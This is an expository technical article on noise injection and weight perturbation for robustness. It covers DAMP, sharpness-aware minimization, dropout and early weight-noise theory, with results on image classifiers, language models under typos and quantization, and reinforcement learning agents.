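# Noise injection and weight perturbation for robust language models and reinforcement learning agents

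## What is perturbed, and what robustness means

Noise injection is a family of techniques that train a neural network to perform well despite disturbances. Each training step disturbs some part of the computation (the input, an internal vector, the network's parameters, or the action an agent takes). When the parameters are disturbed, the technique is called weight perturbation. Researchers expect that a network that tolerates disturbances in training will tolerate others later, such as a misspelt question or a robot leg heavier than the simulated one.

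Researchers developed many of these methods on images. In *Improving robustness to corruptions with multiplicative weight perturbations*, Trinh, Heinonen and colleagues (2024) introduced DAMP (Data Augmentation via Multiplicative Perturbations), which multiplies each weight by a random factor near 1 during training. DAMP makes image classifiers more accurate on blurred or otherwise damaged pictures. They tested only image classifiers, and they suggest exploring natural language processing and reinforcement learning next. They also acknowledge that their proof covers only a simple feedforward network, without the normalization and attention layers found in current language models. Experiments are needed to show whether the idea also works for text and agents.

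### Networks, language models and agents

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, its weights. Each layer multiplies a vector by a matrix of weights and passes the result through a simple nonlinear function. Training also needs a loss, a number that measures how wrong the output is on one example. For weights $\theta$ and $N$ examples with inputs $x_k$ and correct answers $y_k$, the training loss is the average

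$$L(\theta)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\ell(\theta,x_k,y_k).$$

The gradient $\nabla_\theta L$ lists, for every weight, how fast the loss rises as that weight grows. A gradient step moves all the weights a short way in the opposite direction:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta-\eta\,\nabla_\theta L(\theta),$$

where $\eta$, the learning rate, sets the length of the step. In practice each step uses a small random batch of examples, which gives the procedure its name, stochastic gradient descent. If one pictures the loss as height and the weights as a position on a map, training walks downhill. It may stop in a flat place, where moving the weights a short distance hardly changes the loss, or in a sharp one, where the same move raises it a lot.

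A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A lookup table gives each token a vector, its embedding. The layers then turn these vectors into new vectors, the hidden states, and the last layer produces a probability for every possible next token. The usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. Developers first train the model on a very large body of text, then fine-tune it by continuing the same gradient steps on a smaller collection, such as instructions paired with good answers. Unlike a pixel, which can become slightly brighter, a token cannot change slightly, because an edit replaces it with another token or splits it into several. Small noise can instead be added to embeddings and hidden states, which are ordinary vectors.

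Reinforcement learning has no answer key. At each step $t$ an agent observes a state $s_t$ and takes an action $a_t$; the environment returns a reward $r_t$ and moves to a new state with some probability $P(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)$. The policy $\pi_\theta(a\mid s)$, here a network with weights $\theta$, gives the probability of each action in each state. The return is the total reward of an episode, $\sum_t \gamma^t r_t$, where a discount factor $\gamma$ below 1 makes later rewards count for less. Training aims at the highest expected return $J(\theta)$. Policy-gradient methods run the policy for some episodes, called rollouts, and then make the actions that preceded high reward more probable:

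$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\,G_t\Big],\qquad G_t=\sum_{k\ge t}\gamma^k r_k.$$

The weights now move up this gradient. Unlike noise in a classifier trained on a fixed set of pictures, noise in the policy changes the training data as well as the computation, because the policy also determines which states the agent visits. The same scheme applies to a language model trained with reinforcement learning, where the state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the rollout is a complete answer.

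### Four ways in which the methods differ

Methods differ most visibly in what they perturb. For text inputs, the simplest approach adds perturbed copies of the training examples, which *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) describes as needing few resources and noticeably helpful against natural variation. NEFTune, a fine-tuning method for language models, adds random noise to the embeddings. *Same Question, Different Words* (2025) makes a harmful change to the hidden states of a single layer. For agents, *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) describes two earlier formulations. In one, the agent takes an altered action with a fixed probability. In the other, it takes a blend of the clean action and the altered one. Some methods fit more than one category. Dropout, which switches off random units of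 a network, looks like noise on hidden states, but Trinh and colleagues describe it equally well as multiplying all the weights attached to a unit by a random 0 or 1.

A second difference lies in how the method chooses the change. Random perturbation draws it from a distribution, and training lowers the average loss under the draw. Worst-case perturbation looks for the most damaging change of bounded size. For a change $\xi$ added to the weights, the two objectives are

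$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{\xi}\big[L(\theta+\xi)\big]\qquad\text{and}\qquad \min_\theta\ \max_{\|\xi\|\le\rho} L(\theta+\xi).$$

Drawing a random perturbation takes almost no computation. Finding the perturbation that maximizes the loss requires a search, so methods usually approximate it using the gradient. Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) updates the weights with the gradient taken at this approximate worst point, and each step takes about twice as long as in ordinary training.

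The relative effect of additive noise depends on the size of the weight. Additive noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 changes a weight of 2 by about 5% and a weight of 0.01 by about ten times its own size. Multiplicative noise with the same standard deviation changes each by about 10%. The distinction between additive and multiplicative noise applies only to numbers, so it doesn't cover typing errors, and a blend of two actions is neither additive nor multiplicative.

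Whether noise is a training tool or a hazard depends on when it is applied. DAMP perturbs the weights only during training. *Beyond Autoregression* (2026), a study of language models for analog chips, adds noise to the weights of finished models to simulate the imprecision of the hardware. Noise can also be present at both stages. *Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of more than sixty simulated control tasks, compares agents that meet a disturbance in both training and testing with agents that meet it only in testing. The researchers ran PPO, a widely used policy-gradient algorithm, on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, and added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 or 0.15 to the observed state or the action. Performance fell quickly as the noise grew, especially when the agents had trained without noise.

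That result supports the more modest claim for noise injection, that training with a disturbance protects against the same disturbance later. DAMP depends on a stronger claim, that noise in the weights protects against damage to the input.

| What changes | Method or setting | How chosen | Scale | When |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input text | Perturbed copies of training examples | Random | Replaces characters or words | Training |
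| Input to an agent | Sensor noise on the observed state | Random | Additive | Training and use |
| Embedding | NEFTune | Random | Additive | Training |
| Hidden state | Perturbation at one layer | Worst case | Additive | Training |
| Weight | DAMP | Random | Multiplicative | Training |
| Weight | SAM | Worst case | Additive | Training |
| Weight | Analog hardware noise | Random | Additive in the device, multiplicative in simulation | Use |
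| Action | Blend of clean and altered action | Worst case | Weighted average | Training |

### Five meanings of robustness

The survey *Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025) defines robustness as how stable or correct an output stays when the input changes or comes from a different distribution than the training data. This is a reasonable start, but it assumes that the weights and the environment are fixed, and weight perturbation requires both to vary. This section distinguishes five meanings of robustness.

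A corruption is a change to an input that no adversary chose. Image benchmarks use noise, blur and weather. For text, *When Ambiguity Meets Atypicality* (2026) uses wrong autocompletions, faulty autocorrections and single-letter typos. In *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) built a typo generator and tested 18 open models with it. The generator follows each language's keyboard layout and leaves numbers unchanged, so that a maths question keeps its answer. With roughly one typo per ten words, the Qwen models' scores fell from over 50 to about 45 on Belebele, a multiple-choice reading test, but barely changed on a test of logical inference.

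An adversary chooses inputs by searching for the edit that does the most harm. In *Reasoning Robustness of LLMs to Adversarial Typographical Errors*, Gan, Zhao and colleagues (2024) used the gradient to find the words with the most influence on the loss, sampled typos for them, and kept the version that made a refusal to answer most probable. They repeated this for each further edit. The accuracy of Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small model of that period, on the grade-school maths problems of GSM8K fell from 43.7% to 38.6% after one edit and to 19.2% after eight.

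In a *shift in the data*, the input comes from a different population than the training examples, though nobody has damaged it. *The Science of Evaluating Foundation Models* (2025) gives sentiment analysis and translation as examples, since people write differently across regions and platforms. In *Prompt-Robust Language Models*, Sadrieh and Štefánik (2026) fine-tuned four models on 48 datasets and tested them on 11 datasets from tasks absent in training, with several wordings of the instruction for each. Performance still varied by 40–57% depending on the wording, after every method they tried. The literature uses "shift" inconsistently, so a claim of robustness to it is hard to interpret without knowing what shifted. *When Ambiguity Meets Atypicality*, for example, counts both corrupted and adversarial inputs as distribution shift.

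The most common way to perturb a language model's weights directly is quantization, which rounds them to a few bits to save memory. In *Quantization Inflates Reasoning*, Lian, Krichene and colleagues (2026) rounded Qwen3-4B to 4 bits with the simplest method, round-to-nearest. Its score on AIME25, a set of 30 competition problems, fell from 76.7% to 50.0%, or from 23 correct answers to 15. Its average on three general benchmarks did not fall (63.7 before, 65.3 after), so anyone who checked only those would have called the model robust. The samples are small, and more careful 4-bit methods scored between 70% and 80% on the same AIME25 problems. The size of the drop thus depends on how the rounding changes the weights as well as on the number of bits.

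The environment itself may also change how it responds to an agent. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (2024) separates this from altered observations, which mislead the policy but leave the true state untouched. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025) treats the environment as dependent on physical parameters such as mass and friction. A trainer can vary those parameters and maximize the average return, whereas robust decision processes guard against the worst environment in a given set. Gu and colleagues varied gravity and wind for Ant, a four-legged simulated robot, and torso and foot length for the one-legged Hopper. OMPO, an algorithm built to handle changing dynamics, did significantly worse under these changes than in a stable environment, even though the changes were present in training. Altered actions are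 similar to a changed environment because, if something replaces the agent's action before it takes effect, the agent cannot distinguish that from a world in which the original action has different consequences.

Papers also measure robustness differently. Gu and colleagues mostly report performance in the environment where the agent will work. *Beyond Autoregression* separates the gap between two models before any noise from the loss that the noise caused. Neither measure is enough alone, because a model that already performs at chance level will show no drop under noise, and so will look perfectly robust if judged only by its drop.

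### Robust in one sense, fragile in another

Gan and colleagues provide the simplest demonstration, because they compared chosen typos with random ones. Gemma-7B solved 39.9% of the GSM8K problems in clean form and 40.3% with random typos, which is no real difference, but only 29.8% with four typos chosen by the attack. The random test alone would have suggested that Gemma was robust to typing errors, which the attack showed to be false. Mistral-7B lost accuracy in both tests, falling from 43.7% to 39.2% with random typos and to 27.1% under attack. These are old models and the exact figures say little about current ones, but the reason for the gap is general. Few of the possible edits do serious harm, and random sampling seldom hits them. The same holds for vectors. In a space of a million dimensions, a random direction typically has only about a thousandth of its length along any given direction,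 so random noise hardly ever moves far in the worst one.

Worst-case training does not protect against every milder change, because its search finds the worst case only within the set of changes it considers. Korkmaz (2023), in *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness*, tested policies for Atari games with both optimized attacks on the screen image and plain alterations such as brightness, blur and small rotations. In JamesBond, the score was 285 under the attack but 45 under a change of brightness and contrast, even though that change was much smaller on a measure that approximates human perception. Policies with state-of-the-art adversarial training were more vulnerable than ordinary policies to several of the plain alterations. For text, *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* makes a compatible but weaker point, that adversarial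 training strengthens a model against the types of attack used in training.

Even among harmless-looking text changes, testing with one kind is a poor substitute for testing with another. *FLUKE* (2025), a framework for testing language models, found that linguistically valid rewordings exposed failures more often on average than spelling errors. Name recognition was an exception, as one would expect of a task that relies heavily on spelling.

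Sadrieh and Štefánik found a similar difference between familiar and unfamiliar tasks. One of their methods, PPCL, adds a penalty to the loss whenever two wordings of the same question lead to different output probabilities. On validation data, it gave both Llama models the most consistent outputs of any method. On unseen tasks this advantage disappeared, and on the smaller Llama model PPCL was the least consistent of the methods that train on several wordings. They did not tune the strength of the penalty separately for every model, which might account for part of the result. But the penalty clearly improved consistency on the validation data, so poor tuning is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

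## Random weight noise and corrupted inputs

The claim that weight noise protects against corrupted inputs is about thirty years older than DAMP. In *Synaptic Weight Noise During MLP Learning Enhances Fault-Tolerance, Generalisation and Learning Trajectory*, Murray and Edwards changed each weight by a random percentage of its size during training. They gave a fuller account in *Enhanced MLP performance and fault tolerance resulting from synaptic weight noise during training* (1994). They had analog chips in mind, whose arithmetic is imprecise, and most people then assumed that imprecision could only harm learning.

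Murray and Edwards trained small networks to tell pictures of eyes from pictures of other parts of a face, and others to recognize letters on a 5-by-5 pixel grid. The noise reached 40% of a weight's size and shrank to 1% as training converged. Because results varied with the random starting point, they trained 35 networks at each noise level. Accuracy on unseen face images rose from 67.9% without noise to 75.4% at the 40% level. Training with noise also made the letter networks more robust to Gaussian noise on the input, and the networks for both tasks lost less accuracy when weights were deleted at random.

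Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, studied noise on the input instead. Suppose that a network with outputs $y_k$ trains on a squared-error loss $E$, and that each training input receives fresh noise of variance $\eta^2$. Bishop showed that, with plenty of data and small noise, this training has the same minimum as noiseless training on

$$E+\frac{\eta^2}{2}\,\Big\langle\sum_{k,i}\Big(\frac{\partial y_k}{\partial x_i}\Big)^2\Big\rangle,$$

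where the angle brackets stand for the average over the data. The added term is large wherever the output changes quickly with the input, so the noise favours smoother functions. Mathematicians call such a penalty on derivatives Tikhonov regularization. The same kind of calculation gives the penalty for noise in the weights.

### The penalty that small noise adds

Let $\xi$ be a small random change to the weights $\theta$. A second-order Taylor expansion gives

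$$L(\theta+\xi)\approx L(\theta)+\sum_i g_i\,\xi_i+\frac12\sum_{i,j}H_{ij}\,\xi_i\xi_j.$$

Here $g$ is the gradient and $H$, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives. Its diagonal entry $H_{ii}$ measures how sharply the loss curves when only weight $i$ moves. If the noise has mean zero, the gradient term averages to zero. If the noise is also independent across weights, the terms with $i\neq j$ average to zero too, leaving only the terms that contain the average of each $\xi_i^2$.

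For additive noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, that average is $\sigma^2$ for every weight. For multiplicative noise, weight $i$ changes by $\theta_i$ times a random number with standard deviation $\sigma$, so the average is $\sigma^2\theta_i^2$. The expected loss therefore rises by

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{2}\,\mathrm{tr}\,H=\frac{\sigma^2}{2}\sum_i H_{ii}\quad\text{(additive)},\qquad \frac{\sigma^2}{2}\sum_i\theta_i^2H_{ii}\quad\text{(multiplicative)}.$$

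Suppose a model has two weights, $\theta=(0.1,\,1)$, with $H=\mathrm{diag}(10,\,1)$ and $\sigma=0.1$. Additive noise raises the expected loss by $0.005\times(10+1)=0.055$, and multiplicative noise raises it by $0.005\times(0.01\times10+1\times1)=0.0055$. A larger $\sigma$ for the multiplicative noise would close this tenfold gap, but no choice of $\sigma$ changes which weight contributes most. Under additive noise, the first weight accounts for 0.05 of the 0.055, because the loss curves most sharply there. Multiplicative noise hardly moves that weight, so the second accounts for 0.005 of the 0.0055. The two kinds of noise therefore favour different solutions, and multiplicative noise penalizes sharp curvature only lightly when the weight is small.

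Multiplicative noise has another advantage in networks of ReLU units, which output zero for a negative input and the input itself for a positive one. Multiplying all the weights that enter such a unit by 10 and dividing those that leave it by 10 does not change the network's output. For an incoming weight, $\theta_i^2$ rises by a factor of 100 and $H_{ii}$ falls by the same factor, so the multiplicative penalty stays the same. The additive penalty does change, so training can lower it by rescaling the weights without making the network more robust.

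Murray and Edwards had already derived the multiplicative formula for squared error, where $H_{ii}$ splits into two parts. The first part contains the squared derivative of the output with respect to the weight. It penalizes networks that depend heavily on a few weights, which explains why their networks tolerated deletions. They also argued that it pushes hidden units towards being firmly on or off, so that a small change in the input seldom flips one, and this was their explanation for the tolerance of noisy inputs. The argument depends on units whose output levels off at 0 and 1. ReLU units level off only on the negative side, so the explanation applies to them only in part, at best. The second part multiplies the remaining error by a second derivative and can be negative, so noise can lower the expected loss when the weights are not at a minimum.

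All of this holds for small noise, and Murray and Edwards concede that their expansion is not quantitatively valid at 40%. But very small random noise has little effect. In a network with $P$ weights, additive noise moves the weights a distance of about $\rho=\sigma\sqrt P$, and the penalty is $\rho^2/2$ times the *average* curvature over all the weights. A worst-case change of the same length follows the direction in which the loss rises most. Accordingly, Li and colleagues (2023) found in *Revisiting Random Weight Perturbation for Efficiently Improving Generalization* that random perturbation needs a much larger magnitude than adversarial perturbation, and that noise of this size hinders convergence. When they added the loss at the unperturbed weights to the objective, random perturbation performed as well as SAM or slightly better. Their method can compute its two gradients in parallel,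 whereas SAM must compute them one after the other.

Too much noise also reduces accuracy. *Convergence Analysis of Two-Layer Neural Networks under Gaussian Input Masking* (2026) trained small image classifiers with each input multiplied by $1+\kappa Z$, where $Z$ is standard Gaussian noise. At $\kappa\approx0.2$, the simplest network became more accurate on clean images and a convolutional network kept its accuracy of about 71%. Both networks' accuracy fell steadily as the noise grew further.

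Whether random or worst-case methods work better can depend on the size of the disturbance the trained network faces. In *Incorruptible Neural Networks*, Jacobson, Feinberg and colleagues (2026) trained networks to withstand random noise in their weights. SAM, a worst-case method, beat every random setting when that noise was small but performed poorly when it was large.

### How DAMP turns damaged inputs into weight noise

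The expansion shows that weight noise favours weights whose neighbourhood is flat. It does not show why flatness in the weights should help with a blurred photograph. Trinh and colleagues supply the link with an observation about a single neuron. Before its nonlinear function, a neuron with weights $w$ and inputs $x$ computes $w\cdot x$. If a corruption adds $e$ to the inputs, then

$$w\cdot(x+e)=\big(w\circ(1+e/x)\big)\cdot x,$$

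where $\circ$ and the division work entry by entry. A changed input with the original weights thus gives the same sum as the original input with rescaled weights.

For example, let the weights be $w=(2,-1)$, the input $x=(1,3)$ and the noise $e=(0.1,-0.3)$. The clean sum is $2-3=-1$. The corrupted input is $(1.1,\,2.7)$, which gives $2.2-2.7=-0.5$. Multiplying the weights by the factors $1+e/x=(1.1,\,0.9)$ instead gives $(2.2,\,-0.9)$, and with these weights the clean input also gives $2.2-2.7=-0.5$.

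Trinh and colleagues extend this from one neuron to the loss of a whole network. Let $S$ be the training set and $g(S)$ the same set after a corruption $g$. Their Theorem 1 states that some set of factors $\xi_g$ and some constant $C_g>0$ exist for which

$$L(\theta;\,g(S))\ \le\ L(\theta\circ\xi_g;\,S)+\frac{C_g}{2}\,\|\theta\|^2.$$

The loss on corrupted data is thus at most the loss on clean data with rescaled weights, plus a term that grows with the size of the weights. The proof has four steps:

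1. The corruption moves each input by a bounded amount, and so shifts the output of every layer by a bounded amount.
2. Provided that the loss's gradient with respect to the input does not change too abruptly, the resulting rise in the loss is at most a first-order term plus a multiple of the squared shift. The squared part goes into $C_g\|\theta\|^2/2$.
3. In the first-order term, a layer's weight matrix multiplies the shift in that layer's input. As with the single neuron, one can rewrite this as a change in the matrix acting on the unshifted input. The proof does so for every layer and averages the results.
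4. If the loss surface curves upward around $\theta$, the loss plus its first-order change cannot exceed the true loss at the changed weights, which is $L(\theta\circ\xi_g;S)$.

Nobody knows $\xi_g$ in advance, because nobody knows which corruptions a network will meet. DAMP draws random factors instead and minimizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim\mathcal N(1,\sigma^2I)}\big[L(\theta\circ\xi;\,S)\big]+\frac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta\|^2.$$

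The second term is ordinary weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights. Each training step goes as follows:

1. Draw a batch of examples and split it into $M$ equal sub-batches.
2. For each sub-batch, draw a new factor for every weight from a Gaussian distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation $\sigma$.
3. Compute the gradient on that sub-batch with the weights multiplied by their factors.
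4. Average the $M$ gradients, add the weight decay, and update the *unperturbed* weights.

The split adds little computation because each example passes through the network only once. Averaging several noise draws over the same examples would require a separate pass for each draw. Trinh and colleagues gave each of eight graphics processors one sub-batch and one noise draw, and measured about the same training time as for ordinary stochastic gradient descent.

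The published DAMP algorithm takes the gradient at the perturbed weights and applies it unchanged. By the chain rule, the exact gradient of the average loss also multiplies each entry by that weight's noise factor. Without this factor, the noise has no average effect on a purely quadratic loss, and the penalty derived above disappears. A reimplementation that multiplies the weights by the noise in the forward pass and uses automatic differentiation includes the factor automatically. Trinh and colleagues describe DAMP as injecting noise into the forward pass, which suggests that they intended to include it.

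### Gaps between the argument and the method

The identity divides by $x$, so it fails wherever an input is zero. Zeros are rare among the pixels of a normalized photograph but common inside a network, since ReLU units output exact zeros. If a corruption activates a unit whose output was zero, scaling the weight on that output cannot reproduce the effect, because the product is still zero. Changing one of the receiving neuron's other weights could give the same sum, but then each factor would no longer correspond to the change in its own input. Inputs close to zero can require factors that the noise almost never produces. An input of 0.01 that rises by 0.1 requires a factor of 11, while Gaussian factors with $\sigma=0.1$ almost always fall between 0.6 and 1.4.

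The required factors also depend on the example. The damage $e=(0.1,-0.3)$ corresponds to factors of $(1.1,\,0.9)$ for the input $(1,3)$, but $(1.05,\,0.7)$ for the input $(2,1)$. DAMP, however, uses one draw for a whole sub-batch, which was 256 images for ResNet50, a standard convolutional network. Theorem 1 partly addresses this objection, since its $\xi_g$ is a single set of factors for the entire training set.

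That single set raises a different problem. In the proof, the formula for each factor in $\xi_g$ divides by the gradient of the training loss with respect to that weight. Trinh and colleagues expect their fourth step, which needs upward curvature, to hold at the end of training but not necessarily before. By then those gradients are close to zero, so the required factors may be enormous. Weight decay prevents division by zero by keeping the gradients from vanishing, but it doesn't make the factors resemble draws from a narrow distribution around 1.

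Murray and Edwards had pointed out another mismatch long before. A change in an input affects every neuron that reads it, so it is equivalent to scaling all the weights on that input by the same factor, whereas weight noise is independent from one weight to the next. For this reason, they called the effects of input noise and weight noise "quite distinct". In a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 neurons, DAMP applies a million independent factors, but any corruption of the input corresponds to only 1,000, so most of DAMP's noise doesn't correspond to any input corruption.

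The bound may be very loose. It requires only that corruptions move each input a limited distance. Because pixel values have a limited range, even replacing every photograph with a blank rectangle meets this condition. No training could make a network classify blank rectangles correctly, so the inequality holds in this case only because $C_g$ can be large. DAMP replaces $C_g$ with a fixed $\lambda$, which was 0.0001 for ResNet50.

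Even if some corruptions could be simulated perfectly, robustness to them might not carry over to real ones. Trinh and colleagues assume that it does, citing earlier work in which training on Gaussian noise helped with other types of damage. Their own results were mixed when they trained a small network, ResNet18, on CIFAR-100 images and applied one chosen corruption to half of each batch. Training on zoom blur lowered the average error across corruptions more than DAMP did, but it made the network worse on clean images and on brightness changes. Training on other corruptions also protected against the chosen one but made the network worse on some others. DAMP did better than ordinary training on every corruption tested and kept the accuracy on clean images.

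Finally, the proof covers only plain feedforward networks, which limits what it can explain even for images, because ResNet50 has normalization layers and the vision transformer that Trinh and colleagues tested also has attention.

Given these gaps, the theorem works better as a motivation for DAMP than as a guarantee. A more modest argument avoids most of the objections. If the inputs of a neuron receive independent noise of variance $\tau^2$, the variance of its weighted sum is $\tau^2\sum_iw_i^2$. Under multiplicative weight noise it is $\sigma^2\sum_iw_i^2x_i^2$, and under additive weight noise it is $\sigma^2\sum_ix_i^2$. In the first two cases, smaller weights reduce the variance, and an input with zero weight contributes nothing to it. In the additive case, the variance does not depend on the weights, so reducing them does not help. Multiplicative noise therefore encourages some of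 the same behaviour as input noise, although it does not reproduce any particular corruption.

### Results on images

Trinh and colleagues tested DAMP most thoroughly on ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 categories. They trained ResNet50 for 90 epochs (passes through the data) with only basic cropping and flipping, and repeated each run with three random seeds. They compared DAMP with dropout, SAM and ASAM, a variant of SAM that scales the worst-case change to each weight by that weight's size. They tuned the strength of each method on held-out training images.

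They then trained ViT-S/16, a small vision transformer, only once per setting because of the compute required. Here they also compared the methods at equal running time. In about 41 hours, SAM and ASAM completed 100 epochs, while DAMP and dropout completed 200.

| Network | Method | Epochs | Relative training time | Error on clean images (%) | Error on ImageNet-C (%) | Average error on nine harder sets (%) |
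|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | Dropout | 90 | 1 | 23.6 | 61.7 | 76.6 |
| ResNet50 | DAMP | 90 | 1 | 23.8 | 58.6 | 74.2 |
| ResNet50 | SAM | 90 | 2 | 23.2 | 60.2 | 75.8 |
| ResNet50 | ASAM | 90 | 2 | 22.8 | 58.9 | 74.7 |
| ViT-S/16 | Dropout | 200 | 2 | 28.74 | 66.90 | 79.63 |
| ViT-S/16 | DAMP | 100 | 1 | 25.50 | 57.85 | 74.76 |
| ViT-S/16 | DAMP | 200 | 2 | 23.75 | 55.58 | 72.15 |
| ViT-S/16 | SAM | 100 | 2 | 23.91 | 55.56 | 73.42 |
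| ViT-S/16 | ASAM | 100 | 2 | 24.01 | 55.13 | 72.55 |

ImageNet-C applies 15 types of damage, each at five levels of severity. The nine-set average in the last column mixes several meanings of robustness distinguished earlier. It covers ImageNet-C, a similar collection with ten other types of damage, sketches, cartoon versions, undamaged but difficult photographs, and images altered by an adversarial attack.

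The ResNet50 results are the better evidence for DAMP's main claim. Its error on clean images was about the same as with dropout, so its 2.4-point advantage on the harder sets cannot come from better classification overall. DAMP gained 6.3 points on drawings and 5.2 on cartoons, but did half a point worse than dropout on ImageNet-A, a set of difficult natural photographs. Its lead over ASAM was only half a point, and ASAM made fewer errors on clean images, though it took twice as much computation to train.

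For the vision transformer, the large gap between DAMP and dropout is harder to interpret because DAMP also lowered the error on clean images by 5 points. Much of the 7.5-point gain on the harder sets may therefore reflect better learning in general. Training for a second hundred epochs did not help dropout but improved DAMP on almost every test, which is consistent with weight noise acting as a strong regularizer. When Trinh and colleagues added two modern augmentation methods, which blend pairs of images and apply random transformations, DAMP's average lead over dropout shrank to 1.7 points, so augmentation probably provides some of the same benefit.

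DAMP and ASAM are nearly tied. DAMP led by 0.4 points on average at equal running time, or by under 0.3 points without the adversarial attack in the average. Each method was run only once, so a difference this small could easily be chance. DAMP trailed ASAM on ImageNet-C and was behind both SAM and ASAM at equal epochs. On smaller image datasets, also at equal epochs, ASAM was the most accurate on both clean and corrupted images. Trinh and colleagues describe DAMP on their project page as most effective for large models on large datasets.

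DAMP's protection against corruptions did not extend to adversarial attacks. The fast gradient sign method moves each pixel a small fixed step in whichever direction raises the loss. ResNet50 trained with DAMP misclassified 88.3% of the images attacked this way, compared with 23.8% of the clean ones. Dropout was slightly worse at 90.7%, but neither network is usable under even this simple attack. These results fit the earlier observation that random draws seldom find the most harmful direction.

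Trinh and colleagues also tested a version of DAMP with additive noise, on the smaller image collections and at several noise levels. This version was only slightly more robust to corruption than ordinary training and less robust than DAMP. The result is consistent with both the variance calculation above and the fact that ReLU networks can reduce the effect of additive noise by rescaling their weights, but the experiment did not distinguish between these explanations. It also used noise of the same absolute size for every weight, so it does not show how additive noise would perform if its size varied from layer to layer.

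*Suppress and Diversify* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method that selects the early filters of a network whose outputs change least when the image is corrupted, and adds altered copies of them. In its comparison of about ten methods on ImageNet-C, DAMP ranks near the top with an accuracy of 41.4%, against 39.2% for an ordinary network and 42.7% for the new method without strong augmentation. Yang and colleagues took DAMP's figure from the original DAMP paper, where it appears as the 58.6% error in the table above, so the comparison doesn't show whether another group would obtain the same result. DAMP's 2.2-point gain over the ordinary network is also less reliable than it looks, because the two numbers come from different laboratories.

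### Dropout and the shape of the noise

Trinh and colleagues treat dropout as DAMP with a different noise distribution. Standard dropout multiplies all the weights applied to a unit's output by the same random factor, which is 0 with probability $p$ and $1/(1-p)$ otherwise, so it has mean 1 and variance $p/(1-p)$. DropConnect, a related method, draws a separate 0 or 1 for each weight. The idea behind dropout predates its name. Jim, Horne and Giles, reviewing early work on noise, credit Sequin and Clay (1990) with showing that randomly disabling hidden units during training helps networks cope when units fail.

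DAMP's theory does not easily explain why DAMP was more robust than dropout. For ResNet50, Trinh and colleagues used dropout with $p=0.05$, which gives the factors a standard deviation of about 0.23, more than twice DAMP's 0.1. Dropout also applies the same factor to every weight that multiplies a given unit's output, exactly as the neuron identity requires, and normally draws new factors for each example. By that identity, dropout should imitate corruption more faithfully than DAMP does. One plausible reason for DAMP's advantage is that dropout deletes a few units completely and leaves the rest almost unchanged, whereas DAMP changes every weight a little. If so, the shape of the noise matters at least as much as how closely it corresponds to an input corruption.

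Liu (2026), in *Variational Kernel Design for Internal Noise*, makes a similar argument for noise on hidden states. In the late layers of an image network, the useful information is often how much stronger the evidence is in one region than in another. Multiplying the values for two regions by positive random factors changes their ratio by a finite amount and usually preserves a clear ranking. Setting one value to zero destroys the ratio and is as likely to overturn a clear ranking as a narrow one. Liu therefore uses positive factors that average 1 and vary smoothly across neighbouring positions in the image. Unlike DAMP, which mainly reduced errors, this noise mainly improved calibration, the match between a network's confidence and how often it is right. Calibration improved on ImageNet and on seven selected corruptions from ImageNet-C. On the corruptions, log loss also improved, but accuracy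 was only competitive with that of other methods.

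## Worst-case weight perturbation and flat minima

Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) replaces random noise with a small change to the weights in the direction estimated to increase the training loss most. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization* (Foret, Kleiner and colleagues, 2020) introduced SAM to improve generalization, meaning accuracy on new examples from the same source as the training data. Better accuracy on such examples does not establish that SAM also protects against corrupted inputs.

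### How SAM chooses its perturbation

SAM looks for weights where the loss stays low even after the most damaging change of length $\rho$ or less:

$$\min_\theta\ \max_{\|\xi\|_2\le\rho}L(\theta+\xi)+\lambda\|\theta\|^2.$$

The last term is weight decay. Foret and colleagues solve the inner maximization with a linear approximation. With $g$ for the gradient at $\theta$, the loss at the changed weights is roughly $L(\theta)+g\cdot\xi$. For a change of limited length, this is largest when $\xi$ points along the gradient and uses the full length:

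$$\hat\xi=\rho\,\frac{g}{\|g\|},\qquad L(\theta+\hat\xi)\approx L(\theta)+\rho\,\|g\|.$$

To first order, SAM minimizes the loss plus a penalty on the length of the gradient. At an exact minimum the gradient is zero, so the worst weight change of length $\rho$ raises the loss by about $\rho^2/2$ times the largest curvature in any direction. For random noise, the increase depends on the average curvature instead.

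One update has four steps:

1. Compute the gradient $g$ on a batch of examples.
2. Move the weights uphill by $\rho g/\|g\|$.
3. Compute the gradient again, on the same batch, at the moved weights.
4. Return to the original weights and take an ordinary downhill step using the new gradient.

The computation doubles because steps 1 and 3 each require computing a gradient, and step 3 has to wait for the result of step 1.

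Consider a network that multiplies its input by two weights in turn and should output 1 when its input is 1. Its loss is $L=\tfrac12(w_1w_2-1)^2$, with gradient $(w_1w_2-1)\,(w_2,\,w_1)$. At the point $(2,1)$ the loss is 0.5 and the gradient is $(1,2)$, with length 2.24. For $\rho=0.1$, SAM first moves the weights by $(0.045,\,0.089)$, where the loss is 0.753 (the linear approximation gives 0.724) and the gradient is about $(1.34,\,2.51)$. It then applies this gradient at the original point. With a learning rate of 0.1, SAM steps from $(2,1)$ to $(1.87,\,0.75)$, while ordinary gradient descent steps to $(1.9,\,0.8)$.

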